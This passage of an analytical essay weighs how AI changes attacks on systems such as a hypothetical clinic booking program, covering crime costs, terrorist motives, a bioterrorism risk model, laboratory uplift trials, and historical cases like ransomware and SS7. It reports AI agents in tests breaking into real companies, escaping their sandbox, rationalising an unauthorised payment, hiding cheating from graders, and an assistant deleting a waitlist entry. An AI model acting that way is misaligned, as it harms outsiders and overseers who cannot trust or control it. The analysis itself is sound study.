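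Laundering, which means hiding where stolen money came from, also depends on things software can't produce. AI can write the messages that recruit money mules, but it does not increase the number of people willing to lend a bank account or stop banks from reversing payments. Technology can lower the cost of laundering, and Carlini and colleagues note that Bitcoin made illicit payments easier. But breaking into many computers does not guarantee much income. Murphy and Stone note that the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its victims paid only about $250,000.

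AI may lower an attacker's risk of arrest. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as the tools they reuse and the hours they work. Murphy and Stone expect AI agents to remove many of these clues, because an agent can write new tools and work around the clock. Other clues remain, including payment trails. A criminal who uses a company's AI model also leaves records with that company, and Anthropic monitors its models for such misuse. Schneier expects this monitoring to help for a few months at best, because criminals can run freely available models on their own computers.

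In the thief example, the risk of conviction cost $1,000 per theft. Halving that risk would raise average earnings from $3,000 to $3,500. This is a much smaller gain than the thief made when the work per clinic fell from $2,500 to $100. Arrest matters more to a criminal with a lot to lose, and AI cannot shorten prison sentences.

Physical access is the clearest example of a cost that AI does not lower. If a clinic keeps its old records on a computer with no network connection, somebody has to go there to attack it. At $200 a visit, reaching such computers in all 400 clinics would cost $80,000 even if the exploit were free, and the visitor could be caught at any of them. Attacking industrial equipment over a network is a different problem, and AI has improved at it quickly. An early version of Mythos Preview failed a test that simulated industrial systems, but Epoch AI reports that the released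 version completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

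## Attacks that people could make but did not want or think of

Some attackers would go after the clinics even if they lost money on it. For example, somebody with a grudge could change the records to harm patients. For such attackers, premise 2, that those who found the flaw would have used it, depends on whether anybody wants to harm patients and has thought of using a booking program to do it.

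People have asked the same question about terrorism for much longer. Almost anyone can kill strangers with everyday objects, yet very few do. Perhaps few people want to, or those who attack strangers want something other than a high death toll, or the easy methods have not occurred to them. All three explanations may be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts about AI.

### Too few people who want to kill

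In May 2010, days after a car bomb failed to explode in Times Square, Schneier's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* gave three reasons why the United States had been so safe since 2001. Attacks are harder than films suggest, because plotters have to find people and materials and keep a conspiracy together without making a mistake. There are also few terrorists, and most of those behind the major foiled plots were amateurs who could not have carried them out. Finally, small attacks no longer impressed the supporters al-Qaeda wanted to reach. But Schneier wrote that an attack is easy for a loner who wants to "go out with a bang". Difficulty therefore can't explain why so few loners attack, and a shortage of motive is the likelier reason.

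Eight years later, Schneier (2018) applied the argument to computers in *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?*. Experts had been warning of a catastrophic cyberattack by terrorists for about fifteen years, but none had happened. Schneier thought the most important reason was that "there simply aren't a lot of terrorists out there". He also quoted Rob Graham, another security researcher, who thought that violent people and technical people have different motives, so most people who would want to commit such an attack could not.

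Schneier and Graham both attribute the absence of attacks to a lack of suitable attackers, but their explanations have different implications for AI. Better tools would change little if hardly anybody wants to attack, but AI may supply the missing skill if some people want to attack and lack only that.

### Attackers with other aims

The essayist Gwern's *Terrorism Is Not Effective* starts from the observation that most terrorists are bad at killing people. Of more than 19,000 attacks since 1968 in one database, only 35 per cent injured anyone. Lone killers with little preparation have killed dozens of people at a time, far more than die in most attacks by groups that had years to plan. In Nice in 2016, one man with a rented truck killed at least 84 people.

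Stupidity or fanaticism might explain poor methods in one group, but Gwern doubts that either explains them in nearly all groups over centuries. Gwern concludes that members want things that a more effective campaign would often not give them, above all the company of their comrades and the excitement of an elaborate plot.

This account fits groups better than loners, who have no comrades to impress. It also has at least one large exception. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose nerve gas killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted mass death and had plenty of money, but it lacked competence. According to Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the cult turned to gas only after several failed attempts to make biological weapons.

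### Methods that had not occurred to anyone

In 1982 someone in Chicago poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and put the bottles back on shop shelves. Seven people died, and the maker recalled about $100 million worth of Tylenol. The attack had been possible for decades, because shops sold medicine in unsealed bottles. Other people copied it afterward, hundreds of times by one press count. Manufacturers then added tamper-evident seals, and Congress made product tampering a federal crime.

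Trucks had been in mass production for about a century before driving them into crowds became a recognized trend among terrorists. Since neither the trucks nor the crowds were new, some people conclude that earlier terrorists hadn't thought of it.

A lack of ideas does not easily explain the absence of some attacks, because other people had already thought of them. Between about 2001 and 2005, commentators openly discussed why terrorists did not run over pedestrians, stab people or shoot shoppers, and no wave of such attacks followed. Attackers had also used vehicles against Israelis before the method spread to Europe. Samuel Byck tried to hijack an airliner in 1974 to crash it into a government building, and Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor* described such an attack in 1994, seven years before terrorists carried one out.

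The timing of the vehicle attacks is better explained by a change in motive than by a new idea. If terrorists had lacked only the idea, the attacks should have risen soon after commentators published it. They rose a decade later, when the Islamic State was recruiting widely and urging its followers to make small attacks that al-Qaeda might have thought unworthy of a member's life. The Tylenol copycat attacks, by contrast, came quickly and without any new ideology. But the news reports that gave people the idea also showed them that it worked, which may persuade people who would never act on a suggestion. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the idea or the proof that it worked mattered.

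### What each explanation implies for AI

Suppose that 1,000 people want to commit a mass killing, and 900 of them could already do it by a simple method. An AI system that taught the other 100 would increase the number of capable attackers by only 11 per cent. For a much harder attack, perhaps one of the 1,000 has the skill. If AI raised that number to 100, there would be 100 times as many capable attackers. Uplift, the amount a tool adds to what a person can do, is therefore small for attacks that are already easy and may be very large for hard ones.

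The rarity of easy attacks is evidence that few people want to attack. The rarity of hard attacks is much weaker evidence of this, because people may want to carry them out but be unable to.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an early 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who worries about attacks that are hard to carry out. He warns that a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If few people have both the skill and the motive for such an attack, AI can increase their number without making anybody more malicious. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, points out in the same article that biological attacks are extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year. This is evidence against the idea that skill soon leads to attacks, but it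 concerns people who chose to spend years studying biology. The people who would gain this skill from AI would not have been selected in that way.

If Gwern is right about motives, AI uplift will lead to fewer deaths than attackers' new skills would allow, because many attackers will still choose spectacle over effect. But tedium may be part of why they avoid effective methods, and AI is good at tedious work. Righetti estimates from past plots and surveys that, of the people who would spend a month preparing an attack, about 32 per cent would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. On those figures, a tool that cut a year's work to three months would quadruple the number of people who persist to the end.

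A shortage of ideas would be the easiest limit for AI to remove, because a language model can list methods for anyone who asks. The vehicle cases suggest that a list alone would change little. AI can do more when it fits the idea to the person and the target. Someone angry with the local health service may never have heard of the booking program, but an AI agent asked for ways to disrupt the clinics could identify the program, examine it and find the flaw. (An agent may also find and use a flaw when nobody has asked it to do harm.)

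### The record of biological attacks

Debates about AI, skill and motive most often concern biological weapons. Batalis puts the number of biological attacks in all of history at less than a couple of dozen. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. With so few cases, she says, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

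One argument for expecting far worse attacks than the mild record shows is that technology, including AI, keeps reducing the knowledge and resources a small group would need to start a pandemic. The danger would also come from people who believe, perhaps out of concern for animals or for suffering in general, that the world would be better without humans, rather than from terrorists with political demands. They would see a small attack as adding to suffering without bringing their goal any nearer, so they would be missing from the record of small attacks even if they existed.

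Critics have made several replies:

- Hardly anyone wants everyone dead, and the few who do are unlikely to be organised enough for years of secret work. Large institutions and more ordinary people may be a greater danger.
- The FBI's suspect for the anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was himself an anthrax researcher, which suggests worrying about experts with good laboratories more than about amateurs with chatbots.
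- Defenders will have AI too. A company that sells made-to-order DNA could use it to spot suspicious customers.
- Outsiders can't check the claim that a small group could make such a weapon, because the experts who believe it withhold their reasons for safety.

Defenders of the argument grant that experts are the greater danger today, but say the number of people in top laboratories is fairly stable while the number of others with the necessary ability is growing. They also think biology favours the attacker for now. Screening of DNA orders is far from universal, and Transformer reported in early 2026 that no American rule required it.

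The point about missing extremists is sound, but it only removes a reason for comfort and doesn't show that such people exist. The experts' secrecy is a harder problem, because anyone who doesn't know their reasons can reasonably give their conclusion less weight. It should still get some weight, since there are good grounds for keeping such reasons private.

### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti, then at the research organisation GovAI, tried to put numbers on one part of this danger. The study covers attacks by one to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, that start an epidemic and kill more than 10,000 people within three years. It multiplies five factors for each group of possible attackers:

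chance per year = people with the education and money × share who could make a virus × share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles × share who would try in a given year × chance that a release starts an epidemic

A sixth factor, the average number of deaths per epidemic, converts the result into expected deaths. The AI scenario assumes future systems that enable an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and that also help with planning. The main inputs are:

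| Group | People | Could make a virus: now / with AI | Would overcome practical obstacles | Would try each year, per million: now / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% / 40% | 67% | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Science or engineering degree | 20 million | 1% / 11% | 26% | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Others with enough money | 200 million | 0.1% / 1% | 26% | 0.01 / 0.02 |

Righetti puts the chance that a release starts an epidemic at 20 per cent. Simulations that allow for the uncertainty in each input give a yearly chance of 0.15 per cent now (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4 per cent). With AI and no new safeguards, this rises to about 1.0 per cent (range 0.15 to 13 per cent), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

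The motive figures are the weakest inputs. Righetti reviewed past cases and judged that about two people with science degrees in 30 years might have turned to an epidemic weapon if they could, or about 0.01 per million people per year. Known plots by Americans to assassinate their president suggest about 0.1 per million, and Righetti's figure of 0.03 lies between the two. The public record also leaves out plots that failed early or the police kept quiet. Reports of Americans trying to use the poison ricin imply about one case every three years, but some specialists Righetti interviewed believed the true number was over ten a year, about 30 times as many.

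Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of non-specialists who would try, because an attack that looks more likely to succeed attracts more people. Multiplying the central values in the table, without the simulations, separates this assumption from the effect of skill:

| Yearly chance of an epidemic attack | Motive as now | Motive doubled among non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Skill as now | 0.16% | 0.20% |
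| Skill with AI | 0.69% | 1.14% |

Skill alone raises the risk about fourfold and motive alone by about a quarter, but together they raise it sevenfold. With today's skills, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for about three quarters of the risk, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. In the AI scenario, their share falls to about a fifth. The critics who worry most about insiders could therefore be wrong about a future with much more capable AI, even if they are right about the past.

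Six biosecurity specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1 per cent a year now and 0.6 per cent with AI. The specialists' medians alone were 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. This agreement is weaker support for the model because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft before they answered, and because their individual answers varied so widely that some ranges did not overlap.

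### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

Righetti's scenario depends on how much AI improves a beginner's chance of succeeding in a laboratory, and written tests may predict that poorly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. People disagreed about whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work.

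In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, in a study for the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models with the safety filters off, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks.

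So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. AI users did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect.

The trial is more informative about large effects. A standard 95 per cent interval for the difference in completion runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. Righetti, who also helped run the trial, had set the threshold for the AI scenario at a gain of 10 points. Models from mid-2025 had therefore probably not reached that threshold, although the trial's tasks were only a stand-in for those in the scenario.

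More recent work suggests that a new trial might find more uplift. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that some of the failures came from wrong advice rather than poor laboratory skills. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory.

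The effect is already large on computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave biology questions to ten people without a science background and programming tasks to 47 people with one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Doing well on computer tasks is far from being able to build a working weapon, but the difference between this result and the laboratory trial shows how much AI's effect depends on the task.

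The newest trial adds little evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an exercise in which novices wrote plans with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model helped them materially. But the sample was small and included one extreme result, which is a reason to treat the result as inconclusive rather than as evidence of no effect. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

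Even a large trial with current models would not fully reproduce an attacker's situation. Volunteers have a stocked laboratory and can work openly, whereas an attacker has to work in secret but may have more time and a stronger motive. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

### What a short record can bound

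No lone attacker has started an epidemic in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. If the yearly chance was constant over that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 12 per cent. That limit rules out some alarming claims about the past, but it hardly helps to choose between Righetti's two estimates. Twenty-five years without such an attack would have a 96 per cent chance if the yearly risk is 0.15 per cent, and a 78 per cent chance if it is 1 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 300 years without an attack, and both biology and AI would change during that time.

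The small death tolls are also a poor guide to the worst case. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the five deaths in 2001 are almost no evidence of how many people a contagious disease would kill. The 2001 attack was also one that somebody could carry out with the skills of the time.

A record of small, easy attacks is more useful for estimating how many people want to do harm. Anyone who hates one of the 400 clinics, for example, can already smash its windows or phone threats to its staff without knowing anything about software. If the clinics have had almost no such trouble in nine years, few people probably want to hurt them, and AI will not change that by making the booking program easier to attack. If dozens of clinics have had threats and broken windows, some people do want to hurt them, and may have left the patient records alone only because they lacked the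 skill or had never heard of the program.

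## AI agents that break in without a criminal's motives

An AI agent can interfere with a system even if nobody wants to harm the system's owner. Australia's intelligence agency for cyber security relays a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes (ASD, 2026). The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. A patient who asks an assistant for the earliest appointment at one of the 400 clinics could set off an attack on the booking program in a similar way.

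Most people with the skill to break into a clinic don't do it, partly because of the cost, but also because they may fear prison, value their reputation, think it wrong, or have no use for what they would find. Premise 4, that AI agents face the same limits as people, holds for the clinics only if these restraints or good substitutes also work on an agent pursuing a task. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed cases that test this.

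### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

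Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat program. After failing against the intended target, it found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead. This happened in four runs. In the most aggressive one, the model downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. The model had picked the company for its name. The company's service had only a few hundred users, so a criminal looking for money would have had little reason to choose it.

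Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, had to break into a different fictional company. It published a malicious program in PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the program within the hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new programs to check them for malware. One company's system leaked a login, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Criminals also plant malicious programs in public stores, but they would be unlikely to choose security companies as victims.

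An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one real company, which it mistook for part of the exercise. Criminals also scan the internet for weak systems, so one might well have found the same company. Unlike a criminal, the model stopped when it recognised that the company was real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time.

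In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then came across an outsider's machine, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in. It collected passwords and read one person's personal information. The machine's value to a criminal played no part in the choice.

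### Why the models carried on

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models arguably had good reason to think that everything they encountered was simulated. In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this judgement. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, by continuing to try to finish the task even when this could do harm. It found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task.

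The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said that the evidence came from real systems at only about 1 per cent of its steps.

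Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without these signs. It dropped the original plan every time only when it was given a line of text saying explicitly that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the program in 22 per cent of replays.

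Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but it assumed that the attack was authorised. Replays show how much depended on that assumption:

| Information that Anthropic added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, almost always only to read |
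| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

A notice on the booking program saying that access is forbidden might protect the clinics quite well from an agent like Opus 4.7, though it would make no difference to a thief, who already knows this. But the effect of an instruction can wear off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when it was reminded of the exercise's limits immediately before its next step, and 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

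### Medical statistics and test answers

OpenAI's agents broke into systems without a criminal's motives. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that an internal agent without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data.

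OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the portal hosted aggregate figures on health spending. A criminal would have found little there to sell or hold to ransom, but the figures were what a researcher of medical spending would look for.

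The most serious incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can build exploits. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its agents had escaped their isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the test answers. OpenAI later reported that they had run commands on 41 servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. A criminal could plausibly target Hugging Face too, and might sell the credentials or demand a ransom, but would have almost no use for the test answers.

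The difficulty of the test helps to explain why the agents looked elsewhere. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI found that its models "rarely gave up", and an agent that kept trying to solve these tasks had few options besides looking elsewhere.

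Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, so the problem is not specific to how one company trains its models.

### Whether human restraints work on an agent

In Schechter and Smith's model, a thief subtracts the expected cost of a conviction from the expected loot. An agent has no freedom or savings to lose, so the threat of prison does not directly deter it. The nearest substitute is a lower score in training, which discourages only the misconduct that the scoring program detects. OpenAI found that some models had received rewards for cheating and for probing systems outside their task, and that both became more common during training. Models also sometimes tampered with their outputs to hide cheating from automated graders.

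The law can still deter the companies that run agents, and they can respond by changing how they train and control those agents. But to respond, a company has to know what its agents have done. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the 19 cases OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October happened in May or June, and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later.

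Reputation also matters more to the company than to the agent. Someone who breaks into a clinic may lose friends and a career, but a single run of a model has neither to lose. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when it was told they were private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. This suggests that the model is somewhat sensitive to an audience, but the difference was in what it admitted, which gives no reason to think that an audience would have prevented the attack.

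Conscience has a closer counterpart in AI models, which developers train to refuse harmful actions. Unlike deterrence, a trained refusal does not depend on the chance of getting caught, so it can work where no threat would. But the developer can weaken it, as OpenAI did for the ExploitGym test, and a model can reason its way past it. Forlini describes an OpenAI model that found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and used it to make an unauthorised payment. The model considered whether this was ethical and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

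Better training can strengthen this restraint. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had left some exercises in respecting limits out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so their rates are hard to apply to real attacks.

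AI agents, like criminals, have little reason to attack systems they have no use for, but the two have uses for different systems. A thief with patient records needs a buyer or a victim who will pay, while an agent needs only some prospect that a system will help with its task. The agent may choose a system because it has a familiar name, has a nearby network address or seems likely to hold an answer, which all have little to do with the owner's wealth. It has no reason to enter a system that is irrelevant to its task, even if a criminal could make a fortune there.

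### How much the test conditions explain

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argued that the Hugging Face incident was more about containment than about attackers, and that the outcome still depends on long-established security basics. The test conditions support this view. In its exercises, Anthropic told models to break into something without saying where they had to stop, and in several cases they could not reach the intended target. Anthropic and OpenAI had both turned off safeguards that their customers' agents normally have. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public coding agent, the tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level in preliminary experiments.

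The known cases are also few. Anthropic's first review found that six of 141,006 test runs had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious as the four. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that a notice does not always mean a break-in. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, but nobody can calculate a rate from this because the total number of agent runs is unknown.

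Even at a rate of one in 23,500, a million runs would include about 43 break-ins. That would be far too high an estimate for ordinary agents, which are seldom told to hack anything, and four of the six runs attacked the same company for the same reason. But a faulty hacking test doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. The Medicare agent was doing research, and the gym assistant was working for an ordinary user. Agents outside laboratories also commonly face tasks they can't complete by permitted means.

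### Different targets and stronger attacks

These incidents show that criminals' past targets are a poor guide to what agents will target. If criminals have ignored the booking program because patient records are hard to sell, that reason doesn't apply to an agent that has a different goal. An assistant told to find an appointment before Friday, at a clinic with none free, could use the flaw to get one. The manager would need to know what tasks agents use the program for and how they behave when it rejects their requests.

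The incidents are much weaker evidence that agents can defeat defences that skilled people cannot. In the three cases from July, the Claude models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. A competent person could probably have entered the same systems. The Hugging Face incident involved more skill, since OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and successfully attacked what the company called "hardened production environments". But no team of skilled people tried the same break-in for comparison, and the agents relied on credentials already exposed on the internet. As the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw showed, people may be able to find a flaw even if nobody has reported it.

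## Known weaknesses that were attacked only years later

Before the consultant's report, the clinic flaw may have been safe only because nobody knew about it. Ignorance can't explain why attackers leave a weakness alone after experts have described it publicly. In four well-known cases, something else held most attackers back for years and then stopped doing so. Each quiet period runs from the first public description or demonstration of the weakness to the first known wave of attacks.

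### Extortion by encryption

In 1989 a program called the AIDS Trojan scrambled the names of files on its victims' computers and demanded a licence fee for restoring them. It failed because the key was inside the program, where an expert could find it. Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, described how an attacker could avoid this mistake with public-key cryptography, in which one key locks data and a different, private key unlocks it:

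1. The malicious program carries only the attacker's public key.
2. On each computer, it invents a random key, encrypts the files with it, locks that key with the public key and erases the original.
3. The victim sends the locked key to the attacker along with the ransom. The attacker unlocks it with the private key and sends it back.

The private key never leaves the attacker, and a victim who pays gets a key that is useless to other victims. Young and Yung built a working virus for the Macintosh that took up less than 7 kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds.

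The paper had no equally good method for collecting the ransom. Its ransom message gave the victim the attacker's phone number. The paper discussed electronic money mainly as something to hold for ransom, by keeping a victim's digital cash encrypted until the victim handed over half.

Many experts dismissed the danger. In a second article called *Cryptovirology* (2017), Young and Yung recall people telling them that no victim would ever pay. They also recall a reviewer saying that their 2004 book on the subject had "little practical use". Schechter and Smith took the idea more seriously, and in 2003 listed it among the ways a thief could profit from a break-in.

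Criminals tried other kinds of computer extortion in the meantime. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of "blockers", which locked the screen but did not encrypt the files. According to Sophos' *CryptoLocker Ransomware*, victims could ignore the demand and remove such programs with security software.

Collecting payment was harder to solve. *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues, 2018) explains that early extortionists asked for prepaid vouchers such as MoneyPak and Ukash. Shops sold each kind only in some countries, so fewer victims could pay, and the law could compel the voucher companies to reverse a payment or trace its recipient. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, was available almost everywhere, and nobody could reverse a payment.

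CryptoLocker, which encrypted files and accepted bitcoin, appeared on 5 September 2013. *Behind Closed Doors* traced 795 ransoms paid by the end of January 2014, worth about $310,000. Huang and colleagues later traced more than $16 million from 19,750 likely victims of ten kinds of ransomware over two years. Both figures are minimums. In 2017, Young and Yung cited an estimate of $1 billion a year. That is more than a hundred times the yearly amount that Huang and colleagues traced, so ransomware's total revenue was very uncertain, but the attack had clearly become common.

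The rise of ransomware was easy to miss at first. A year after CryptoLocker appeared, Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gave ransomware one sentence and still ranked bank passwords as the best thing a criminal could steal from a consumer, "though that best is not very good". The ranking was reasonable given the figures of the time, as Herley could cite an estimate that fake antivirus programs brought in $97 million. But it covered only what consumers own, and extortionists soon found that organisations would pay more, including a Los Angeles hospital that paid $17,000.

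Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life* names two things that extortionists had lacked: communication that the police could not easily monitor, and payment outside financial regulation. It reports that they gained the first in 2004, when the Tor network made anonymous communication practical. Encrypting ransomware stayed rare for nine more years, so payment was probably the greater obstacle. Bitcoin did not remove that obstacle immediately. CryptoLocker appeared four years after Bitcoin, probably because ordinary victims first had to be able to buy bitcoins. Young and Yung describe how publicity then helped the attack spread, as news of ransoms attracted more criminals, whose attacks made more news.

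### Text messages and German bank accounts

Phone companies use a signalling system called SS7 to pass calls and messages between their networks, for example when a customer travels abroad. Schneier (2017) writes in *Criminals are Now Exploiting SS7 Flaws to Hack Smartphone Two-Factor Authentication Systems* that the network accepts whatever it is told. Someone with access to SS7 can claim that a customer's phone has moved to another network and receive that customer's text messages.

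PYMNTS's *O2 Confirms Hack That Wiped Out Some German Customers Bank Accounts* dates public knowledge of the SS7 weakness to around 2014. In December 2014, German researchers demonstrated at a hacker conference in Hamburg how to intercept calls and messages. One of them had shown in 2008 that SS7 could reveal a phone's location. Another researcher later tested the attack on US congressman Ted Lieu's phone, with his consent. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited SS7 flaws to empty Germans’ bank accounts* reports that John Hering, founder of the security company Lookout, said at the time that the average person need not worry about most such attacks.

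In mid-January 2017, thieves used SS7 to empty bank accounts in Germany. According to Finextra's *Hackers exploit SS7 telco flaw to raid German bank accounts*, they first tricked customers into revealing their passwords, phone numbers and account details. They then redirected the banks' text messages containing the code to confirm each transfer. The phone company O2-Telefonica confirmed that the attack had come through a foreign operator's network.

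German banks had been sending codes by text message for years, so the potential gain from intercepting them was not new. The most likely change is that thieves could now get access to SS7. Help Net Security says they probably bought it, and Schneier cites a newspaper's figure of about 1,000 euros, which the money from one emptied account could cover. But no public evidence shows when access became that cheap, or whether earlier thieves had just not thought of combining it with stolen passwords.

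The SS7 case differs from the ransomware case in two ways. First, governments and surveillance contractors were already using the SS7 weakness, according to *We Were Warned About Flaws in the Mobile Data Backbone for Years* (2017), an article on Lieu's website. Hering's reassurance was therefore about who was attacking, and it stopped being true when a different group got the same access. Second, the thefts may have been small. O2-Telefonica spoke of "selected German customers", and IBTimes UK's *SS7 hack* reported that the affected banks and the amounts stolen were unknown.

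### Cars without immobilisers

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless it detects a chip in the owner's key. Canada has required immobilisers in new cars since 2007, but the United States does not. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research body, 96 per cent of other makers' models had an immobiliser as standard by the 2015 model year, compared with 26 per cent of Hyundai and Kia models. A thief could start a car that lacked an immobiliser by forcing the ignition lock. The affected models date back to 2011, and anyone could see from their specifications that they had no immobiliser.

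Thefts first surged in Milwaukee, where teenagers shared the method and videos of their joyrides on social media. About two thirds of the cars stolen there in 2021 were Hyundais or Kias. In the summer of 2022, videos on TikTok and YouTube spread the method across the country. The institute counted 1.6 theft claims per 1,000 insured Hyundais and Kias in the first half of 2020, and 11.2 in the first half of 2023. In February 2023 the two companies offered a free software update for about 8.3 million cars, and the American road safety regulator linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

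The national videos can't have started the thefts, because Milwaukee's came first, but they can explain the spread. The videos taught a method and also supplied a motive. Professional thieves had little reason to choose these mostly cheap cars, but many of the new thieves wanted a ride and an online audience, which gave them a reason to steal cars they could not sell. As with the Tylenol copycats, it is hard to separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the proof that it worked.

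### Default passwords and the Mirai botnet

Many routers, cameras and video recorders ship with a standard factory password that their owners never change. In 2010 Ang Cui and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University scanned the internet and found more than 540,000 devices that gave full control to anyone who entered the factory password. In 2012 an anonymous researcher took over about 420,000 devices, many of which had a factory password or none. The researcher used them to map the internet and published the results the next year.

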